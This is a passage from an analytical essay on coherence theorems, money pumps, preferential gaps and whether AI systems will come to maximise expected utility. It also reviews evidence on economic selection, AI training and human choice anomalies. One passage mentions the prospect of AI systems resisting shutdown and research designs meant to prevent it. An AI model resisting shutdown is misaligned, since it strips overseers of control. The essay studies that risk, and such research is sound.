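Proponents can use money-pump arguments instead, but these have disputable assumptions, so the first premise would no longer rest on mathematics alone. The completeness axiom is necessary for expected-utility maximisation, and Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume it.

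### An egg, a dollar and a wedding album

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls *preferential gaps*, which are one of two ways to lack a preference. The other is indifference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is *indifferent*, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but if this is a preferential gap, adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. An agent with a preferential gap will still end up with one of the options if it has to choose, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

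Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to assign equal utility to any two options between which the agent has no preference, so B would have the same utility as both A and A+. A and A+ would then have equal utility, although the agent prefers A+.

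Suppose it starts with A+. Someone offers it B for A+ and, if it accepts, A for B. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may accept both and end up with the egg but not the dollar.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, so it now refuses A and keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer anything it could have had to the album. The rule also didn't make it act against a preference, since it had none between A and B. Thornley shows that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

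The rule is less helpful if the better egg comes last. Suppose the agent starts with A, can swap it for B, and can get A+ only by then swapping B for it. If the agent keeps A, it misses A+, which it prefers. The rule doesn't prevent this because it applies only to options the agent has already refused, and the agent hasn't refused anything yet.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) deals with such cases by having the agent compare whole plans. The agent rules out keeping A because swapping twice leads to A+. Of the plans that remain acceptable, it may follow any that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule while reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, so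 the first premise is false as stated.

### What incompleteness might cost

Several commenters on Thornley's post thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One said the term loosely covers any proof that agents following certain principles have a certain property, and that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. The commenter compared Thornley's title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because real elections may not meet the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that people can use the term as they like, but that the first premise is still false. He did not invent the stronger definition. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online reference page, describes these results, with caveats, as showing that an agent with no consistent preference ordering must be pursuing dominated strategies. The objection seems to be a fair criticism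 of his title, but the argument he criticizes still fails.

Another commenter tried to prove the missing theorem by arguing that if an agent can't compare two goods, an exploiter can get it to swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. That would establish completeness, an ordinary money pump would establish transitivity, and the rest of the proof would follow from the complete class theorem. But Thornley's rule is designed to block those swaps. Thornley added that money pumps against cyclic preferences show only that preferences should not be cyclic, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A and C has no cycle in its preferences, yet they still aren't transitive.

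A third commenter found a way to take money from that agent. If it is offered a choice between A and C, it will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to upgrade to B and another penny to upgrade to A, which it could have had for free at the start. Thornley answered that an agent that knew the offers in advance would take A immediately. But he conceded that advance knowledge of every trade may be a poor assumption for forecasting what AI systems will do, and that advanced systems may therefore have a reason to have transitive preferences.

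Foresight also leads the agent to pay to avoid having extra options. If A now costs a penny at the start, the agent pays, because if it took C, it would end up with A anyway and be two pennies poorer. But if nobody will offer it upgrades and A is free, it sometimes takes C. Thornley was inclined to call this behavior irrational, but the agent never ends up with something worse, by its own standards, than another option it had.

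The rule also requires memory, and one commenter asked whether an agent could put that memory to better use. This drawback is probably small for software that already keeps a record of its trades.

A more serious worry is that the rule makes preferences complete over time. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, it must act as if it preferred B to A. After many such choices, the agent might be hard to distinguish from an expected-utility maximiser. Petersen calls this the *trammelling concern*. The concern matters to him because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will not resist being shut down.

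Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along, because it could just as well have set off towards the water. He also considers agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, their preferences don't become any more complete. If some do appear, the number of options the agent can't compare limits how much more complete its preferences can become. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* was not persuaded, and thought the proposal just moved all the trammelling to the first step.

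An agent with incomplete preferences need not behave erratically. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of a single one. Such an agent is like a committee that prefers X to Y only when every member does. One commenter on Thornley's post conjectured that the agent acts as though it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it throughout. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem.

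Philosophers are still working out what gaps permit when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has a gap between the contents of the two boxes, which suggests it may take either. But the left box offers the same chances of an egg and an album as the right box, plus a dollar, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must therefore prefer it. If they are right, agents with gaps have to follow some of the same rules as expected-utility maximisers.

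Gustafsson, who asks what rationality requires, rejects the idea that options no longer available should affect a choice. But a machine built to consult a list of its past refusals will keep its money even if that way of choosing is irrational.

### Does any behaviour maximise some utility function?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one of the posts that Thornley quotes. Suppose we grant that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. This rules nothing out, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take whatever an agent actually does from beginning to end, give that history a utility of 1, and give every other history 0:

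*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is the agent's actual history, and 0 otherwise.

By this standard, a machine that never moves is a perfect maximiser, and so is the candidate who paid the dean $60, because he counts as wanting to pay three times and finish where he started.

The usual reply is that the theorems have content once we restrict what utility may depend on. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We can't predict whether it will change its behaviour until we decide which of the two it cares about.

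Gustafsson restricts utility by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if a rational agent has to be indifferent between them. This principle stops an agent from claiming that "contract A" and "contract A when I could have had it for less" are different goods. But a machine may care about distinctions that a rational agent would ignore, so the principle is less useful for predicting what the machine will do.

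Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, assume that utility depends only on the final state. Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, only the room it finishes in has value, and it always stays where it is. If it starts in the red room, it finishes there even though it could have reached the green one, so if it is acting optimally, red is worth at least as much as green. If it starts in the green room, the same reasoning shows that green is worth at least as much as red. The same applies to the blue room. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same, in which case any other behaviour would be just as good.

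Wentworth and Lorell call a policy's revealed preferences inconsistent between two final states if it sometimes reaches one and sometimes the other when both were possible. They prove that a policy is optimal only if all final states have the same value exactly when such inconsistencies link all the final states together. The proof assumes there are no rewards before the final state. If we could add those freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each step it takes.

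The theorem involves no trades or opponents, so it avoids the objection that nobody will bother to pump money out of an AI system. It also extends to approximately optimal agents. But it excludes uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

The theorem doesn't answer Thornley either, because it gives every final state a single value and so assumes completeness. If the robot has a preferential gap between each pair of rooms, staying put never leaves it in a room that is worse by its own standards. The theorem shows that no interesting utility function fits the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot has lost anything.

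A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that a maximiser from this restricted class would be more worrying, but asked for the argument that a superintelligence will belong to it. This seems to be the right question, because restricting utility to final states makes the theorem informative but adds the premise that the system has preferences only over final states. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues, against Shah, that incoherence creates a pressure to change, but this causal claim needs its own evidence.

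### Checking the premises against AI systems

The table gives a verdict on each premise for each kind of target. "Unknown" means that nobody has established it either way.

| Premise | Base model | Assistant | Agent built around a model | Future system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent across prompts and roles | Unmet | Unknown | Met if its designers give it one role, memory and budget | Unknown |
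| Stable preferences | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Resources it can trade | Unmet | Unmet | Met if it controls an account | Probably met |
| Complete preferences | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Preferences about results, not its own conduct | Unmet | Doubtful | Depends on the task | Unknown |

A base model fails nearly everything, because the preferences in its output belong to the characters in the text and change with the prompt.

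An assistant has a more constant character, but users can still ask it to play a role. Andrews recommends giving a model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He does count it against the model if it gives contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question.

Whether two roles played by a model count as one agent may depend on whether they bet with the same money. Suppose a company asks a model to play an optimist, who gives a new product a 0.7 chance of success, and a pessimist, who gives it a 0.6 chance of failure. If they only write reports, nobody loses anything. If both can bet from the company's account, a bookmaker can sell the optimist a ticket that pays $1 if the product succeeds, for $0.70, and sell the pessimist one that pays $1 if it fails, for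 $0.60. The company then spends $1.30 and gets back $1 whatever happens. In that case, de Finetti's theorem applies to the company's system as a whole, even if the two characters have little in common.

Stability is hard to judge because most chat software picks words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. Those answers might reflect indifference, a gap, or preferences that change from one run to the next. Thornley's distinction between indifference and gaps suggests a test. If a model picks A over B in half of a thousand runs, we can offer it B and a slightly better version of A, called A+. If it now picks A+ nearly every time, it was probably indifferent between A and B. If it picks A+ over B only half the time, but nearly always picks A+ over A, it behaves as if it had a gap. One commenter on Thornley's post thought this last pattern would be unnatural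 in an advanced system that can reflect on its choices. Others suggested that it might arise because working out a preference between every pair of options may take too much computation, or because a system may learn its values from people, who also have gaps.

A single version of a model may choose differently as a long conversation goes on, and retraining may change the model's choices further. If an exploiter sells item A to one version and buys it back from another a year later, he has shown that the company's purchases are inconsistent over time, but not that either version had cyclic preferences.

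An agent with a payment account, unlike a chat assistant, has something to trade. But the money belongs to its user, so losing it is a dominated strategy only if the agent acts as though it cares about the money. Similarly, a probability that a model states is a betting price only if the model, or someone relying on it, is willing to bet at that price. Andrews cites work in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

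The step from coherence to danger depends most on the premise that an agent cares about results. Developers reward an assistant for its answers, so it may come to act as if it cared about giving certain kinds of answers and cared little about what happens afterwards. A utility function over final states would then describe it poorly, though it would better fit an agent told to raise a shop's profits by the end of the year. A future system could be like either, or care about both its answers and their results.

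No experiment can confirm the axioms directly, because they cover infinitely many lotteries. Andrews notes that the continuity axiom places no constraint on a finite set of options. He therefore prefers theorems that apply to a finite list of choices, such as de Finetti's. He also reports that researchers have found widespread violations of the axioms in language models. A model that passed a test on a finite list of choices would be coherent on those choices. To conclude that it would also be coherent in untested situations, we would need a reason to think that its preferences there come from the same source as its preferences in the test.

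For hypothetical systems, the theorems therefore support a conditional forecast. If a system is a single agent with stable preferences that satisfy all four axioms, it will choose as if it maximised expected utility. If those preferences are mainly about distant results, this will restrict what it does along the way. Designers could deliberately meet much of the first condition by giving a system one budget, a lasting memory and a goal to achieve by some date. They could also leave gaps in its preferences, as Thornley proposes, without necessarily making it lose money.

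## Does the cost of incoherence make agents coherent?

A money pump shows what somebody could do to an agent with certain preferences. Gustafsson's academic loses his $60 only if a dean makes him the right offers. If no dean ever does, his circular preferences cost him nothing, and he may keep them indefinitely. To predict that an agent will become coherent, we need a causal premise as well as a theorem. The agent's incoherence has to cause real losses often enough to matter, and something has to correct the preferences that caused them.

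No proof can establish that losses from incoherence make agents coherent. Proponents have to test this premise on AI systems or infer it from studies of other agents. Economists asked the same question about firms and traders long before anyone asked it about AI, and psychologists have looked for these losses in ordinary people.

### What would make an agent change

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, lists conditions that probably have to hold before the risk of loss changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect its inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem, and must motivate it to become coherent. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is generally some pressure towards coherence, but it may be so weak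 that it often makes no difference.

Developers could make the change instead. Grace is less sure that coherence would then be a separate motive, because developers mainly want the system's preferences to match their own. If their preferences are more coherent than the system's, matching them will also make the system more coherent.

The condition about motivation is harder to meet than it looks. The academic approved of every swap, even though we say he wasted $60. Grace notes that an agent in his position could infer that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good.

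The problem can spread to everything an agent values. Suppose it is always willing to buy or sell an apple for either $1 or $2. It may then buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar through two trades that it considered fair. It could also buy an apple for $1 and sell it for $2, gaining a dollar. By repeating these trades it can reach any amount of money, so its willingness to make them implies that all amounts are equally good. By that standard, it has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

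People who are slightly inconsistent don't treat everything as equally good. After a series of swaps, they would probably compare what they started with to what they ended up with, and conclude that something was wrong with the swaps. But this means trusting the direct comparison more than the swaps, and the axioms don't require an agent to resolve the conflict that way. It seems safe to assume that a system trained to look after a budget would do so, but the assumption would need an argument for a system with a very different history.

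If an agent becomes more coherent, Grace expects it to stay close to where it started. An agent that doesn't mind whether it trades a red ball for ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort, like a company that stops replacing its chief executive with someone who wants the opposite policies. She therefore thinks more coherent agents will generally look more goal-directed, though she can't say how strong the pressure is.

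### How much does incoherence cost people?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, but no case in which someone was continually exploited because of circular choices.

More useful evidence comes from *preference reversals*. Many people choose a lottery ticket that will probably win a small prize over one that might win a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier ticket. Suppose a woman chooses the safe ticket, but says that it is worth $3 and the risky one $5. A trader can sell her the risky ticket for $5, exchange it for the safe ticket, and then buy that from her for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

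Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. In all four, trading that exploited the reversals reduced either their number or their cost. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

So people can correct an inconsistency quickly when somebody keeps taking money from them because of it. But in these experiments the researchers had to supply the exploiter. Arkes and colleagues also describe a study with real money but no exploiter, in which reversals did not become less frequent over six repetitions. In another study, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one, which is just as inconsistent, more common. The experimenters attributed that increase to their procedure.

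Searches on framing effects and the effect of adding irrelevant options found hardly any evidence of costs. Arkes and colleagues then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new study deserved a closer look. They warn that this lack of evidence doesn't show that there are no costs, because researchers may have taken the costs for granted, or looked for them and been unable to publish a null result.

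Incoherent people may even earn more. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 800 participants in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not.

They also argue that full consistency is too much work for a human. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs. They say this would take over six years of working days at one pair a second, but the correct figure is about 156 eight-hour days. A computer that checked a thousand pairs a second would finish in 75 minutes, so this obstacle may not apply to AI systems. But comparing pairs doesn't catch every inconsistency. Three preferences can form a cycle even if no two of them conflict, and checking a large network of probabilities can be intractable for computers too.

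To find out how much an exploiter could take from ordinary shoppers, Echenique, Lee and Shum devised an index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x*′ at prices *p*′, and each time she could have had the other basket for less. The amount an exploiter could gain is

*p* · (*x* − *x*′) + *p*′ · (*x*′ − *x*),

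and the *money pump index* divides this by what she spent on the two baskets.

For example, when bread costs $1 and cheese $2, she buys two loaves and four cheeses for $10. When bread costs $2 and cheese $1, she buys four loaves and two cheeses, again for $10. Each time the other basket would have cost $8. An exploiter could buy each basket when it costs $8 and sell it to her when she is willing to pay $10. He would make $4 from the $20 she spends, so her index is 20%.

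Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city. 396 of the households made inconsistent purchases at some point. The average index was about 6%, which is $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

The index measures the size of a typical violation, so it does not show that the households lost $12.80 a month. The median household had two conflicting pairs of four-week periods out of a possible 325. The exploiter is also fictional, as Echenique and colleagues say, so nobody collected the money. Some of the inconsistency may not be real, because the data recorded shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons. A statistical test that allowed for this could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational, though the test was biased towards that result.

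A household's inconsistency may last for years because nobody has a reason to exploit it. An experimenter who trades with the same person nine times in an hour puts much more pressure on that person to be consistent than a supermarket does.

### What markets select

An agent that never corrects itself might still disappear because its competitors do better. Alchian (1950) showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* how this could happen even if nobody in the economy planned anything. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows this can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road. Similarly, firms that happen to suit their market survive and grow, and other firms copy them.

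But a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Selection also works only on firms that exist. If every shop in a town prices its goods inconsistently in the same way, none loses customers to a more consistent rival. This could matter for AI, because different companies' agents may share the same inconsistencies if they are built on similar models.

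Alchian also warns against taking long survival as proof of good judgment. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

Firms can improve by trial and error, but Alchian thought this would lead them to the best position only if they could tell whether each trial had succeeded and never had to do worse before doing better. A short-sighted grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but may have to come down to reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against economic life meeting these conditions. Yet according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim his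 paper as support for their opposing views.

Financial markets seem more likely to punish mistakes. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that traders with wrong beliefs consistently lose money to traders with accurate beliefs, who then determine prices.

In *complete markets*, people can trade on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that long-run survival in such a market depends only on a person's beliefs and her discount factor, which measures how patient she is. Among equally patient people, the market selects for those who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs did not exclude the truth.

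A simple betting market shows how this works. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Carla knows this, but Dev thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, they both divide all their wealth between tickets that pay on heads and tickets that pay on tails, in proportion to their beliefs. Since they pay the same prices, heads multiplies Carla's wealth relative to Dev's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Over ten typical tosses, with six heads and four tails, the ratio changes by a factor of

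1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

After a hundred such tosses, the ratio is about 7.5 times what it was at the start. But suppose Carla also spends 4% of her wealth on other things after each toss, and Dev only 1%. The factor for ten tosses is then

1.22 × (0.96/0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90,

and Dev eventually owns nearly everything, although he is wrong about the coin.

If nobody sells tickets on the coin, Carla can't profit from knowing more about it. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, survival can also depend on people's payoff functions, and the market may fail to select for accurate beliefs. In a later paper, they add that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

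Some traders may even prosper because of their mistakes. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who misjudge how much returns vary and so take too much risk. Suppose shares earn an average of 6 percentage points a year more than a safe account, and the variance of their return is 0.04. If someone keeps a share *w* of her wealth in them, it typically grows faster than the safe account by about

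0.06*w* − ½ × 0.04 × *w*².

A cautious investor who knows the variance might choose *w* = 0.5, which gives her extra growth of 2.5% a year. Another investor is equally cautious but wrongly thinks the variance is half as large, so he puts all his money in shares and gets 4%. After 50 years, his wealth relative to hers will typically have doubled. She made no mistake, because she gave up some growth to avoid a risk she disliked, but selection favours the investor whose wealth grows faster.

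The result assumes that the mistaken investors don't affect prices. Kogan and colleagues call this assumption unreliable, because traders with very little wealth can still move prices by betting on unlikely disasters. These price effects can make it harder for such traders to recover their losses. If the rational investors' preferences lead them to maximise growth, the mistaken ones never survive in the long run.

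Coherence theorems don't distinguish Carla from Dev, since believing that the coin is fair is coherent. The irrational trader in Kogan and colleagues' model also maximises expected utility, but with the wrong probabilities. These results are therefore about which coherent agents survive. An incoherent trader might do worse than Dev, but these results don't show that, and it would depend on whether anyone took the other side of the trader's bets.

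### What AI training rewards

Developers can change an AI system's behavior through training, without waiting for it to go bankrupt. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't have to notice its inconsistencies or want to remove them, so training can make it more coherent even if most of Grace's conditions fail. Training also meets one of Alchian's conditions better than most firms do, because the program scores every attempt.

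Training will remove inconsistencies only if they lower the score. A base model is scored on predicting text by people who disagree with one another, so it would do worse if it made them all agree. A rater who sees only one conversation can't mark an assistant down for contradicting what it told somebody else. An agent trained to run a simulated shop will score worse for trading in circles only if the simulation includes suppliers who offer such trades.

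Forecasting is a more favourable case, because contradictions always make forecasts less accurate than they could be. Take the agent that gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. If we score it by adding up the squared errors, its total error when it rains is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41.

If it had lowered both forecasts by 0.05, its error would have been 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. When it doesn't rain, the same change reduces the error from 0.61 to 0.605. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + ε, subtracting ε/2 from each reduces the error by ε²/2, whether or not it rains. Rewarding accuracy therefore rewards consistency too, but removing a contradiction half as large reduces the error by only a quarter as much.

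Andrews describes two studies that bear on whether this happens in practice. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked language models for logically related forecasts, such as the probabilities of an event and of its negation. They measured inconsistency as the improvement in score that an adversary could guarantee by changing the forecasts, which is 0.005 in the rain example. Even models that reasoned at length gave substantially inconsistent forecasts. More consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

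Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of forecasts. This reduced consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' test, although the training did not target them.

This is the most direct evidence here for the causal premise in AI systems. Training adjusted the model based on how its forecasts scored, and made it more consistent as a side effect. But the penalty for contradictions may not have caused this. Training might instead have made each forecast more accurate, and accurate forecasts can't contradict each other much. If both rain forecasts are within 0.02 of the true probabilities, their sum can't exceed 1.04. If accuracy was the cause, the model became consistent because there was a truth for its forecasts to approach.

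Better information can also matter much more than consistency. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.9. A model that gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.3 is inconsistent, because its probabilities add up to 1.2, but its total expected squared error is only 0.22. A model that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but has an error of 0.5. *Accuracy and Coherence*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that the best balance between the two goals often involves accepting some risk of incoherence.

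Among people, consistency may be unrelated to accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and reported that those with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average. A later version of the paper is titled *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. Arkes and colleagues put the correlation between consistency and accuracy in this research at exactly zero. The language models may have shown a different pattern because some were better forecasters in general, which could have improved both their consistency and their accuracy.

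### Preferences and money

No event can show that a preference was inaccurate, so if a model prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lima and Lima to Rome, nothing that happens later will reveal which answer was the mistake. The forecasting results therefore give little reason to expect training to remove cycles like this one. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's choices among such trips before and after training it on forecasts. If the choices also became more consistent, the training would have changed something more general than the model's forecasts.

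The premise is more plausible for AI agents that handle money. A program could ask a shopping agent for thousands of prices and look for a preference reversal, which nobody would bother to do to a household for $12.80. The same trick might then work on every copy of the agent. Losses could therefore be much more frequent than for people, and the companies that lost money would want to stop them.

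They could do so without making the agent's preferences coherent, for example by limiting how much it can spend or by requiring a person to approve unusual trades. An agent that has preferential gaps but follows Thornley's rule or Petersen's may not lose any money, so its developer has no financial reason to remove the gaps.

Developers can also train for coherence directly. Andrews cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model and found that the models' improved reasoning carried over to new tasks. This makes coherent AI more likely if developers want it, but gives no reason to think that exploitation will force them to train for it. Someone who predicts that agents will become coherent because incoherence is expensive has to explain which losses developers will notice, and why they would respond by changing the agent's preferences when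 a spending limit might be cheaper.

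## What causes anomalies in human choice, and which causes could AI systems share?

A spending limit can stop an agent from losing money without changing whatever made its choices inconsistent. To predict whether an AI system will choose inconsistently, we need to know what makes people do so, and whether the system has the same cause or something that works like it. Psychologists and economists still disagree about the causes. But they have studied choosers as different as professional traders and monkeys, and some explanations fit this range better than others.

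### Three anomalies

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported preference reversals, in which people choose the bet that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

The two bets can be almost equally good on average. In one well-known pair, the expected winnings are

Safer bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 ≈ $3.86

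Riskier bet: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 ≈ $3.85

A dislike of risk can't explain the reversal, because someone who dislikes risk should choose the safer bet and also price it higher.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". One of their suspicions was that people had been careless because nothing was at stake, so they made one group's earnings depend on its decisions and paid another group a flat amount. When people chose the safer of two bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time in the flat-pay group and 70% of the time in the group with real stakes. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was much rarer in both groups.

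Incentives seem to have made little difference to how often the anomaly occurred. The usual reversal made up 27% of all choices without real stakes and 25% with them. Economists have often cited the rise from 56% to 70% as evidence that incentives make the anomaly stronger, but those percentages cover only the cases where people chose the safer bet, which they did less often with real stakes (99 of 273 choices, compared with 127 of 264).

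The *endowment effect* is the tendency to value something more because you own it. It is the usual explanation for why so few mugs changed hands at Cornell, but the owners might also have been haggling. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested for haggling by telling 59 students that a random draw would set the price, so nobody could influence it by exaggerating. The median owner still asked for $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

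Franciosi and colleagues (1996) objected that this experiment did not control for income effects. The owners were richer by one mug, so perhaps they could better afford to keep it. Another of the 1990 experiments largely answers this objection. The experimenters gave mugs to some students, let others buy one, and offered a third group, the "choosers", either a mug or a sum of money. Owners and choosers face the same outcomes, since each goes home with a mug or with cash. Yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Buyers valued it at $2.87, nearly the same as choosers, so most of the gap between owners and buyers came from owners' reluctance to sell.

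The effect also appears when no money is involved. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knetsch in which 56% of students offered a choice between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate took the mug. When students started with one item and could swap it for the other, 89% of those with a mug kept it, and only 10% of those with chocolate swapped it for a mug.

The third group of anomalies led Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to propose *prospect theory* in 1979. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain amount. They also offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% went for the 4,000. If having nothing has a utility of zero, the first majority choice implies

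*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000),

which contradicts the second. No utility function fits both choices. Kahneman and Tversky called this the *certainty effect*. When they turned the first pair into losses, 92% preferred to gamble, a switch called the *reflection effect*. Prospect theory explains such patterns by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains (*loss aversion*), and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

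Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Fifteen of the 17 questions produced a clear majority, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979, but the effects were usually smaller. On the second question above, the new participants split almost evenly, so the majority choices no longer contradicted each other. Many more people still took the 3,000 when it was certain than when it was not.

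The reflection effect was the weakest, appearing in 73% of the tests across questions and countries. Prospect theory could account for 91% of individual choices, but expected utility theory alone could account for 44%. Most people showed only some of the anomalies, so generalizations about how people choose describe the majority on each question more accurately than they describe any one person.

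The replication makes local custom an unlikely cause, at least for the certainty effect, which varied little between countries. It can't separate biology from shared experience, since all the participants used money and two thirds went to university. It also can't rule out a flaw in the questions, since translation would carry the flaw into every language.

### What makes an anomaly go away

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) removed nearly all preference reversals with about three rounds of money-pumping. People can therefore become consistent about bets by losing some money and seeing why, without any change in their emotions or brains.

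What they learned is less clear. Someone who loses money to a trader three times might work out what the bets are worth to her, or might only learn to quote that trader lower prices. To find out which, we would have to test whether her new consistency extended to other goods and to people who weren't trying to exploit her.

An auction can have a similar effect without an exploiter. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found reversals in the first round of an auction whether or not people were paid for their decisions. After five rounds, the usual reversal was no more common than its opposite. This did not happen when people set prices on their own, which suggests that people in the auction learned from the prices others bid, not from repetition alone.

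Experienced traders also show a weaker endowment effect. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) ran an experiment at a show for collectors of sports cards and memorabilia. He gave each participant one of two items of similar value at random, then offered to swap it for the other. As with the mugs, about half the participants should have wanted to swap. About 45% of the dealers swapped, but only about 23% of the ordinary visitors did.

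Dealers might differ from visitors because trading made them less reluctant to part with things, or because people with that reluctance don't become dealers. In the second case, dealers would show less of the anomaly even if trading changed no one's behavior. List found that experience played a significant part. In a second paper with the same title, List (2011) tested this more directly by deciding who would get market experience, and concluded that experience alone can eliminate the anomaly.

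Dealers may still be prone to the endowment effect but not show it for goods they hold only to resell. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted no endowment effect for such goods, because nobody feels a loss when handing over a $5 bill for $6. A dealer who readily swaps a ticket stub might therefore still refuse a good price for his grandfather's watch. But List reports that his results extended beyond the two markets he studied, which is easier to explain if the dealers had learned something general about trading.

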